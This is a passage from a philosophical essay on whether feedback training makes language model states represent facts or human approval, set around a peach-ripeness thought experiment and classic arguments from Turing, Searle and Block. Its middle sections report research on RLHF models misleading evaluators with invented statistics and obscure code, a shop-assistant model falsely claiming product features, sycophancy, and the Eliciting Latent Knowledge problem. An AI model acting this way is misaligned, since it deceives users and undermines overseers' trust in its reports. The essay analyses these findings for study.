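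Wojciech Kryszak makes a related objection in a comment on the 2026 post. Engineers tune a PID controller, which might keep an oven at a set temperature, until its internal states guide it successfully. As with a language model, people decide what counts as success. Both objections resemble the worry that a thermostat has its function only because an engineer gave it one.

Yet a function can depend on people in more than one way. The owner of the soft-drink machine can change what counts as an error by moving the machine to Panama. The shepherds who bred sheepdogs also set a standard, by choosing which dogs had puppies and rewarding the ones that herded well. A sheepdog's dinner depends on the shepherd's approval, not directly on where the sheep are. Still, the brain state the dog uses to follow a straying sheep seems to be about that sheep. It would still be about the sheep if a family bought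 the dog as a pet, because no later owner can change the history in which shepherds set the standard.

The same reply applies to trained networks. If someone buys a fine-tuned language model and uses it only to write fairy tales, its states keep whatever functions training gave them. The exporter who bought the peach network can treat its output "ripe" as a reason to reject fruit, but can't change which connections the rewards strengthened or why. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that people played an essential part in giving a model's states their content, but they claim that the states now have that content whether or not anybody interprets them.

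Cojocariu could answer that the sheepdog sees and smells the sheep. It does, but this answer repeats the demand for direct contact rather than objecting to human standards. The demand rests on another theory of grounding, in which an organism connects with the world by living through encounters with things that matter to it. A child has this connection with dogs before she learns the word "dog". Cojocariu thinks that training on large batches of data can't provide it, even for a system with a camera, so on this view the peach network would fail too.

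This theory rejects premise 1 instead of showing that models fail to meet it. Cojocariu accepts the theory's significant drawback, which is that no test in language could tell a grounded speaker from a sufficiently good imitation.

The PID controller example is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a theory about experience. A defender could say that the controller's designers chose what each of its internal quantities would stand for, whereas nobody chose which state of a language model would track freestone varieties. Or the defender could accept that a controller with the right history has a very simple kind of content. Content would then be common, but Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it requires a mind.

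The complaint that training selects only for acceptable language also applies more to some kinds of feedback than to others. When a unit test sets the reward, the reward depends on what the model's code does when it runs, and nobody judges how the answer reads.

### Does the model represent only appropriate text?

Ruyant takes the "model" in "language model" literally and compares language models with city maps and the equations of a pendulum. People examine a model to learn about something else, and on the account Ruyant prefers, norms of use determine what the model represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon even if someone misuses it to find their way around Brussels.

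On this account, a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. They define this class by removing texts with blacklisted words from the training data, favouring texts that resemble Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuning the model to be a helpful assistant. Talking to a chatbot then means imagining a conversation and using the model to work out how it would go. Ruyant adds that tracking the truth is not one of the model's functions, so we shouldn't regard invented facts as a defect.

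Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that the model represents the world directly, but calls them debatable. The first is that some tokens don't stand for anything, as when some models divide "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". But the letters of "peach" don't stand for parts of a peach either, and we still use them to write about peaches. The second is that developers train these models on text, whereas they would train a model of molecules on data about molecules. But a historian also learns mostly from documents, and she learns about the past. The third is that developers call their products language models. But they also tell raters to reward truthful answers, which seems better evidence of what they want than the name.

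If the makers' norms determine what a model represents, a norm of accuracy should count too. Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text. A ghostwriter who must write what an honest peach grower would say about Elberta peaches needs to know something about them, even though the grower is imaginary. Similarly, a model as a whole may represent a class of texts while some of the states that help it produce them represent peaches. Ruyant asks what users can properly learn about from the whole model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what some of its parts are about.

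This reply doesn't exclude another interpretation. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) concludes that a model's features represent which words occur together until fine-tuning makes them represent human beliefs instead. On that view, the state behind "freestone" is about what people think of the variety and not about its flesh. How well this interpretation fits depends on whether the ratings followed the facts or only the raters' opinions about them.

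The content might also match no human concept. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have partly or wholly alien contents, because they learn under conditions so unlike ours. Suppose the most useful state for earning reward responded to peach varieties that are freestone, widely sold and often mentioned in recipes. That state could be about real peaches, and could be wrong about them, without meaning *freestone* or anything else English has a word for.

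## Does feedback teach facts or approval?

Suppose the fruit-packing plant replaces the worker who tastes the peaches with a rater who only looks at them. She believes that red peaches are ripe and green ones aren't, so she approves the word "ripe" only for red fruit. Of the next 100 peaches, 70 are ripe and red, 10 ripe and green, 10 unripe and red, and 10 unripe and green.

An internal state that tracks ripeness occurs for 80 of these peaches. If it produces the word "ripe", the rater approves 70 times. A state that tracks redness also occurs for 80 peaches, and if it produces the word, she approves all 80 times, although 10 of those peaches are hard and sour. The worker who tastes the peaches would approve 80 times for the ripeness state and 70 times for the redness state. The peaches, the word and the learning algorithm are the same in both cases, so which state gets more approval depends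 on what the person checks.

Even so, this rater's approval will strengthen both states at first. Suppose a network uses the learning rule from the example of the blush unit and the leaf unit, with +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. One of its units is active for ripe fruit and another for red fruit. When both are active, the strengths of their links to the word add up, and when neither is active, the network stays silent. At the start, the ripeness link strengthens by an average of 0.15 per peach and the redness link by 0.20.

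If we keep applying the average change, the network says "ripe" of a ripe green peach more and more often, reaching 77 per cent of the time after about 35 peaches. Then it starts to do so less often. By this point it says "ripe" of nearly every ripe red peach, so those peaches change it little, and the ripe green ones, which the rater always rejects, now affect it more. After a thousand peaches, it says "ripe" of fewer than one ripe green peach in ten. So an inaccurate rater can teach a network roughly what an accurate one would, if training stops early enough.

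In English, "ripe" still means *ripe*, so the network's answer is false for every hard red peach. It is less clear what the network's internal states represent. Once we know a peach's colour, its ripeness makes no difference to the rater's approval, so the test that favoured ripeness when the worker tasted the fruit now favours redness. If the state behind the word represents redness, it is correct about a red peach even when the peach is hard and sour.

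The ripeness unit is a harder case. It gained influence early because most ripe fruit happened to be red. Millikan looks for the condition that explains a state's past successes, which suggests that even this unit came to represent redness. Neander looks at what a state can detect, which suggests that the unit represents ripeness. The unit may also go on responding to ripe peaches long after it has stopped controlling which word appears on the screen. Anyone who could read the unit would then learn more about the peach from it than from the screen.

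### Whose beliefs?

The rater's belief that a peach was ripe is another candidate, because her approval followed that belief in all 100 cases but matched the peach's actual ripeness in only 80. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* claims more generally that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, which people express in the texts they write and in their annotations of a model's outputs. The argument rests on the selection requirement that Coelho Mollo and Millière also use, and that Grindrod describes as a need for functions that involve particular things in the world.

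The claim works well for the rater who looks only at colour. But even when a worker tastes the peaches and is never wrong, his approval depends on ripeness only through his belief that the peach is ripe. If that is enough to make the network's state represent his belief, a perfect rater could never teach a network about peaches. By the same reasoning, the state would represent the button he presses rather than his belief, and the number that changes the weights rather than the button. Anyone who says that the state is about beliefs therefore needs a reason to stop there, just as anyone who says that it is about peaches does.

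A system would earn more reward by tracking raters' beliefs than by tracking facts only if it could detect a pattern in their mistakes. Suppose the plant employs many raters, each of whom is right about 80 per cent of peaches, and the network can detect no pattern in their mistakes. A state that tracks ripeness then earns approval 80 per cent of the time, and no other state the network could form would do better. With the rater who goes by colour, the network could earn more approval by tracking her beliefs, because the camera detects the colour that misleads her.

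The claim that feedback teaches human beliefs rather than facts is therefore most plausible where raters make the same mistake and the model can detect its cause. People who rate language models do share such mistakes. According to Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, raters overlook subtle errors, and earlier studies found that they approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A model can detect all three qualities in its own text. Where raters' mistakes are scattered, there is little reason to think the model learns their beliefs rather than the facts.

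This also limits what we can conclude when a model's states match the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a match isn't enough to give the states content; it must also help explain why the model succeeds at its task. According to the paper, some models trained on text may meet this condition. But if the task is to win approval, a match with the facts about peaches explains success only to the extent that approval depends on those facts.

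*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world without representing it, at least where understanding is concerned. Suppose a model represents only what growers believe about the Elberta peach. It could still give a gardener good advice, because growers know a lot about peaches. It would fail where the growers were wrong, and its training would have given it no way to discover their mistakes.

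*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a closely related problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people can see only what the cameras show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. Engineers train part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and reward the answers they believe to be correct. That part could earn full reward either by reporting what the system's internal states indicate about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the footage would believe. If the training includes only cases in which that person would be right, both methods give the same answers during training. They differ only when the thief succeeds, which is when people most need an honest answer.

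In the diamond example, the system is assumed to have states about the diamond, and the problem is how to make its answers depend on them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more basic doubt, that feedback from people might leave a system without any states about the diamond itself. So if a model's answers change after training, its states may now represent something else, or its answers may no longer follow those states.

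### Convincing and correct

Wen and colleagues measured how far approval and truth can diverge under ordinary RLHF. On a reading task, a model with 7 billion weights received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run the program. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, from careful readers with no time limit for the reading task and from an average of 34 unit tests per program for the programming task.

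The evaluators judged each model before and after RLHF. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose that reward to imitate the students, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a trial.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
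|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this kind of argument | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In all three cases, training barely raised the proportion of correct outputs but made the wrong ones more convincing. On the reading task, the models invented statistics and defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that the students found hard to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The model's earlier attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

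Carelessness alone doesn't explain why the evaluators missed errors. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. But the time limits were tight, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

These results show a change in the models' outputs. To look for a change inside the models, Wen and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activity. A similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. But they built it from a model's "yes" and "no" answers when asked whether it was a helpful AI, so it could easily have missed a state that tracked whether a program worked. Or the models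 may have had no such state, because they could not solve the problems.

### Knowing the answer and saying something else

A model can't have that excuse if it has been given the answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models act as a shop assistant in a simulated market. The assistant had a list of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the feature the customer wanted was listed as present, listed as absent, or not stated. They then compared Meta's Llama-3-8b with a version trained with RLHF for customers' immediate satisfaction.

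When the list said the product lacked the feature, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before RLHF and 67.9 per cent after. When the list didn't mention the feature, the figure rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. Evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of the answers after RLHF the top rating. Literally true but misleading statements, which the paper calls paltering, also became more common and did more harm to the customers' choices than before.

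Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused about the products or had only stopped reporting what it took to be true. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief, *p*. They recorded its claim to the customer, *y*, as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. They took the name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth.

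Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that each of five peach varieties is freestone, and 0.1 for each of five others. If it tells customers that only the first five are freestone, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it tells them that three of the others are freestone too, r falls to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest model's do.

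RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. That is reasonable, since the information could still affect one kind of output after it had lost much of its influence on another. However, the measure of belief is also an output. It shows that the model can still give the right answer in a different format, but not which internal states produce the answer or what those states represent. The information was also in the prompt, so the model only had to keep track of a list rather than anything in a shop.

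Liang and colleagues count sycophancy, which they define as insincere flattery and agreement, as another form of bullshit. In a 2025 test, they added a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions. A larger Llama model then paltered in 19 per cent of its answers, up from none, and used empty rhetoric in 36 per cent, up from 4 per cent. The model's statements about politics therefore depended partly on whom it was talking to. This test didn't compare the model with an earlier version, so it can't show that ratings caused the behaviour.

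A better-known case does point to ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. This is the company's own account, not a controlled experiment, and it describes only what the model said. But it is what we should expect if users approve of agreement largely regardless of whether they are right.

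### Did the representation change?

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models, which had learned only to predict text, with the versions that their developers had trained further. Each model read German texts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. Laubrock also trained probes to make the same judgement from the models' internal activity.

Given one text by a person and one by an AI, a typical probe ranked them correctly about 83 per cent of the time for short chat messages and 97 per cent for newspaper articles. The models' own answers were often no better than chance, and some consistently ranked the pairs the wrong way round. Further training made the answers worse on average. For summaries of textbook chapters, Google's Gemma 3 12B ranked about 88 per cent of pairs correctly as a base model but only about 68 per cent after further training.

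On another task, several base models were bad at judging whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true, although probes could read the truth from their internal states almost perfectly. Here, further training corrected the answers instead of making them worse. So in both tasks the models had information that they didn't use properly in their answers, and training changed how they used it.

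To find where the change happened, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into another while it processed a prompt. He did this for authorship with two models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. In the upper half of these networks, copying the states for the question that followed the text carried over much or all of the change, while copying the states for the text carried over none. In the lower layers, the states for the text did contribute in one of the two models, so the representation had changed somewhat.

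Studies of other properties found something similar. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base models and in models trained to follow instructions, even though the later training rearranged the internal states. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning models to label who did what to whom in a sentence changed their deeper layers a great deal. Probes could recover some of this information before fine-tuning, but they scored only 10 to 26 per cent, so fine-tuning may have added more here than it did for emotion.

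This evidence makes it unlikely that fine-tuning generally replaces states that track facts with states that track opinions. It doesn't refute *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, because that paper's argument is about functions, and a state can acquire a new function while its activity stays the same, as the soft-drink machine's state did in Panama. A probe can show that a state still correlates with the truth of a statement, but not whether training now keeps the state because of that correlation or because the state helps predict what a rater will think.

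In most cases where Laubrock could follow the change stage by stage, it happened during supervised correction, and later preference training added little. His results are therefore better evidence about fine-tuning in general than about ratings.

He also ran an experiment that resembles the 100 peaches. He fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news article. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed. On the chats, its answers followed those of a probe that Laubrock had trained only on news. The model had apparently learned to use features that mark AI writing in news, some of which are more typical of people in chats. Even with correct labels, the training favoured a cue that merely correlated with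 the truth in the training data, so replacing a bad rater with a perfect one would not by itself solve this problem.

### Raters, tests and robots

Feedback from a rater can at least rule out some interpretations of a model's states that next-token prediction leaves open. Prediction favours repeating a popular mistake about a peach variety, but a rater who looks the variety up will reject it. Her feedback is evidence against the interpretation that the states are only about what people usually write. It can't show whether they are about the facts, what she believes after looking them up, or what would convince her in the time she has. With a reward model, the states could also be about what scores well, since an answer can score well for reasons that no rater shares.

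More raters help when they make different mistakes, and more time helps when their mistakes are careless. Raters could also explain their judgements. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback in words, places RLHF at one end of a range because it reduces a judgement to a single number. At the other end, a model trains on the full text of a criticism together with a revised answer. If the rater at the packing plant had to write "I rejected this one because it is green", the engineers would discover her mistake within minutes. The model could benefit too, but only if it can already use the word "green" well enough to apply the criticism.

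Some developers save money by having a model criticise its own answers. Tayal and colleagues report that this works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the system it criticises. A network that has learned to call red peaches ripe will call a hard red peach ripe, then mark that answer correct. Self-criticism can make a model's outputs consistent with one another, but it can't rule out a meaning that the model and its critic share.

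An automatic check, such as a unit test, doesn't rely on a rater's opinion of each answer, so Cojocariu's complaint about acceptable language largely doesn't apply. But "this code is correct" could still mean "this code will pass these tests" to the model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the difference was large when the reward depended on only two simple tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Better tests narrow the gap between the two meanings, but no finite set of tests closes it, and models sometimes optimize for the score instead of the task.

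Such checks also require a procedure that reliably gives the right answer, and no such procedure exists for most of what people talk about. No unit test can establish whether the flesh of an Elberta peach separates from the stone. A program could compare the model's sentence with a database of peach varieties, but the reward would then depend on what people had entered in the database. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* warns that people can easily distort the truths that reach a language model through training texts and ratings, and they could distort a database in the same way.

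Feedback can come from the results of an action instead of people's opinions about peaches. Suppose a robot picks a peach and gets a reward when a sensor in its gripper registers soft flesh. If the soft peaches are the ripe ones, a state that tracks ripeness succeeds 80 times in 80 and a state that tracks redness only 70, whatever anyone thinks about colour. This rules out redness and the rater's belief as what the state tracks, but not softness, which a rotten peach also has. It also doesn't rule out "the sensor will register softness", the machine's counterpart to "the worker will press +1". Engineers could narrow this down by sometimes measuring sugar instead, or by using a sensor that works differently, so that the successes have the peach in common rather than one sensor's reading.

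In a simulator, the robot deals with numbers that a programmer chose to stand for a peach's size, colour and softness. This still removes the rater's opinion of each attempt, but the robot's states might only be about those numbers. If the programmer made every red peach soft, the simulator would teach the same mistake as the rater who looks only at colour, and the robot would not discover it however much it practised there. Moving the robot to a real orchard would expose the mistake, but only if training continued there.

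Vision-language-action models, such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, take in images and instructions and produce a robot's movements. They may be the best current candidates for learning from results. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps some of these models' internal states because of their effect on the robot's surroundings. If they are right, those states are more like the frog's fly detector, which helps the frog only when there is a fly to catch, than a chatbot's states are.

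Their argument is about how such models learn. It doesn't include an experiment on what the models' states represent, and it fits some kinds of training better than others. When a robot learns to copy a recorded movement, the signal is the difference between its movement and the recording. If the person who made the recordings reached only for red peaches, the robot gets a perfect score by reaching for red ones, even if the fruit turns out to be hard. The result starts to affect training once the robot makes its own attempts and the feedback depends on what happens. But if a person watches a video of each attempt and marks it as a success or a failure, the feedback again depends on that person's beliefs.

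Even with a perfect sensor, the robot gets feedback only on the peaches it picks. Suppose it has learned to pick only red ones. Of the 100 peaches in the example, it picks the 80 red ones and finds that 10 are hard, so it can learn that red peaches aren't always ripe. But it will keep leaving the 10 ripe green ones on the tree unless its training makes it try a green peach now and then.

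## Is the right behaviour enough?

Raters, unit tests and the sensor in a robot's gripper all respond to what a system does. If meaning something by a word is just using it correctly, then training that produces the right outputs is enough for meaning. There would be nothing more to find out about whether the blush unit is about ripeness or about the worker's buttons. This is the behavioural criterion, the view that what a system does, or would do, settles whether it understands. Some opponents hold the internal criterion, on which understanding also requires the right processes or states inside the system. Others hold the historical criterion, on which content depends partly on how the system or its words came about.

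Almost everyone accepts that behaviour is evidence of understanding, but they disagree about whether it is also what understanding consists in. Dennett's *True Believers* describes two ways of thinking about belief. In the first, having a belief is like having a virus, a fact about your insides that other people can often guess. In the second, it is more like having talent or style, and a careful answer to whether someone has it may begin with "it depends". A cough is only evidence of a virus, since dust makes people cough too. But it would be odd to ask whether a pianist who can play any piece beautifully also has talent.

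### Three arguments for behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and we ask whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

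Turing defended the imitation game against Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet prompted by thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that the only way to be certain that something thinks is to be that thing. We can't be certain that other people think, but we follow a "polite convention" that everyone does, so it would be inconsistent to demand certainty about a machine that responded just as well. He added that examiners already use a version of the game to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it like a parrot. In his example, an examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The student says that "spring" wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "winter" would, and the student replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

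This argument supports treating good answers as evidence of understanding, but not the claim that understanding is nothing more than good answers. Turing didn't argue for that claim, since he thought the original question too meaningless to discuss. He also treated success in the game as sufficient but not necessary, because a machine might think so differently from us that it lost. The comparison with the student has a weakness, though, because an examiner knows roughly how much a student can memorise and so can tell when an answer probably didn't come from memory. The same answer is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine with an unknown amount of storage.

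The American philosopher W. V. Quine made a bolder claim, which was about meaning itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We learn language by observing how other people speak, and from their encouraging or correcting our own attempts, in situations that everyone present can observe.
2. If a difference in meaning never showed in such situations, nobody could teach it, learn it or check it.
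3. Therefore, there is nothing in the meaning of words beyond what people's behaviour in observable situations can reveal.

Quine could grant that speakers associate private ideas with their words and that language learning depends on innate mechanisms. He thought neither affects whether someone has mastered a language, as long as what she says fits wherever others can check it. Step 1 could almost describe training by feedback. On Quine's view, a system that passed every check would have mastered the language, though the checks on "ripe" would have to include much more than labelling peaches on a belt.

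Steps 1 and 2 make it plausible that some observation could reveal any difference in what two competent speakers mean. They give less support to the claim that anything that passes the checks is a speaker. A child can already see, want and remember things when the lessons start, so the lessons don't have to supply everything that speaking requires.

If a stranger says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word might refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. With suitable adjustments elsewhere, both translations fit everything the stranger says. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, which many people find hard to believe. If no possible situation separated "ripe" from "the worker will press +1", he could also say that there is no fact about which of the two the network means.

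Dennett's argument starts with three ways to predict what something will do. We can use its physics, its design, or the intentional stance, which means treating it as though it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. He imagined a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth but has never thought of people as believing anything. An Earthling hears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to pick up some wine on the way home, and predicts that a car will soon arrive containing a man with a bottle. The prediction comes true whichever route the man takes. Dennett says this would look miraculous to anyone without the intentional stance, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*.

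The Earthling has noticed a real pattern that doesn't appear in the Martian's calculations. Dennett thought that having beliefs consists in being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety, and that only the success of such predictions can confirm that someone has them. This standard is more demanding than it sounds. The peach network doesn't meet it in any interesting way, because the rule "it outputs 'ripe' when it detects a blush" predicts its behaviour just as well as attributing beliefs to it does.

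### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Suppose a man in a story is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can work out, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could give such answers too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

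Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to send out in return. He doesn't know that the first batch is information about restaurants, the second a story and the third some questions, or that the people outside call his replies answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people also send him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well, but he understands only the English. With the Chinese, he does everything a computer would do if the rules were its program. Searle concluded that no program is enough for understanding, however good its output.

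According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he would still understand no Chinese. To critics who might say that a subsystem in the man's head understood Chinese, Searle asked what reason they had to think so, apart from the good answers. He argued that processing information wasn't a good enough reason, since one can describe a stomach as doing that.

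Searle was right that the systems reply needs a reason of its own, because the dispute is about whether good answers show understanding. But his argument about the man who memorises the program has a gap, because something inside a person can have a property that the person doesn't know about. For example, a child can memorise a valid proof without following it, and the proof is still valid. So the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the program he memorised could understand it.

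The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections with things such as hamburgers. Searle first said that anyone who replies this way concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

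This answer is less convincing if a state's content depends on what causes it or on the function it was selected for. On such theories, we should ask about the robot's states, such as one that occurs when a hamburger is in view, rather than what the man makes of his symbols. The man is only a part of the robot, and a farmer can know about peaches even though no nerve cell in the farmer's brain does.

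Searle's man works from finished rules, but we can easily add feedback to the example. Suppose the people outside send in a number after each answer, and the man follows further rules for changing the rule book in response. After an enormous number of answers, the book produces excellent Chinese, but the man still doesn't understand any. So if Searle's argument succeeds, it also succeeds against trained systems. But a defender of selected functions could now reply that some entries may be in the book because of a connection with hamburgers.

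Other critics asked how Searle knew that anybody else understood Chinese, if not by their behaviour. He replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out. He agreed that if we met a robot that behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with thoughts until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He and Turing therefore both accepted behaviour as evidence, but differed over what we should say once we know how a machine works. Searle accepted that machines could think, since he regarded brains as thinking machines. He thought that an artefact would need causal powers equal to the brain's to think, and that a program alone couldn't provide them.

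### The machine that looks everything up

Turing considered a machine that merely plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and he thought that good, sustained answers to questions would show that a machine was doing more than that. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is in effect such a recording, but large enough that no question can expose it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first gave the behavioural criterion its best form. Human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", was so engaging that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. So Block dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A standard objection to behaviourism is that a good actor can behave as if in pain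 without being in pain. Block's definition escapes this objection because it is hard to see how an unintelligent thing could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

Block's machine holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Programmers first list every conversation that two parties could type within an hour, as long as one party's remarks all make sense. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When you reply, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Whatever you type, you get a sensible response. Block thought the machine nevertheless has the intelligence of a toaster, because anything clever it prints, such as a pun, was thought of by a programmer.

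The same could be true of a robot. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send their brains pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, so a team could in principle list a response to every sequence of them. But a camera with a grid of 100 by 100 dots can produce more than 10^3,010 pictures, and a peach network that worked by lookup would need an entry for each.

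Block calculated the number of possible conversations from an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour of conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 conversations. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so the obvious objection is that a machine that stored them all couldn't exist.

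Block answered that the machine doesn't need to be physically possible. The behavioural criterion is a claim about what intelligence is, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He added that the machine might be possible anyway, because if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, there would be no limit to how much could be stored in a small space.

Block's main answer works against anyone who defines understanding by behaviour, but it doesn't count against using behaviour as evidence. We want to know about machines that exist, and the table is too large for any of them to work the way his machine does. A long conversation on subjects that nobody could have foreseen is therefore good evidence that a machine isn't just looking everything up.

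A behaviourist might try to define intelligence in a way that excludes machines that look up their replies. At a conference in 1978, Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources the system needs. Block replied that this concedes the main point against behaviourism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, a lookup machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our own methods may only delay it.

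Block also suggested ways to shrink the machine. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and store the shared openings of conversations only once. It could imitate someone who gets bored and rambles, and fall back on ELIZA's tricks when the table ran out. This mixture of stored text and tricks is a more realistic worry about language models than the full table. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that most models can store only a small fraction of their training text, so they must predict the rest another way. That rules out pure lookup but leaves open how good the other method is.

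Block thought the lookup machine was unintelligent because its processing is so simple. He compared it to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only copies each one's moves against the other. The comparison suggests that the machine fails because its intelligence is borrowed from its programmers, but Block explained in a note that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. His argument excludes only some kinds of processing, so a machine could be intelligent without working as we do. Similarly, Martians who behaved like us but reasoned by different methods could be perfectly intelligent.

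### Three things called "internalist"

Block and Searle are both "internalist" in the sense that they look inside the system. Philosophers also use the word for a view about reference, which neither argument needs. The three views are easy to confuse.

On Block's view, whether a response shows intelligence depends on the processing that produced it. The internal criterion, as usually understood in this dispute, is also a view about processing.

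An internalist about *content* holds that what a state is about depends only on what is inside the system. Putnam argued against this with his Twin Earth thought experiment.

The third view is that understanding requires *consciousness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that Searle links the two, and that people who reject the link could say a program creates understanding without any experience.

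These views lead to different conclusions about the same cases. Someone on Earth and her double on Twin Earth process information in the same way, and presumably have the same experiences, so both understand "water" if either does. Internalists about content add that the two also mean the same thing by it, which Putnam denied. A person can therefore agree with Block about processing and with Putnam about content.

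Views divide differently on the Chinese Room. Searle says there is no understanding, whatever the program. Block thinks that some systems in which a person manipulates the symbols are intelligent, and that others aren't because the causal relations among their states don't match those among ours. On his view, we would need to know the room's rules to decide. Internalism about content gives no answer, because it excludes the surroundings as a source of content without specifying what a system must have inside.

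### Swampman and the lucky network

All three kinds of internalist would say that two systems that are identical inside are also the same in whatever respect the internalist cares about. (An internalist about consciousness might make an exception if the systems were made of different materials.) Under the historical criterion, being identical inside is not enough, because the systems' histories also matter.

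In the best-known example, from 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and destroying his body while, by coincidence, a dead tree turned into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean *house* by "house", because it never learned the word.

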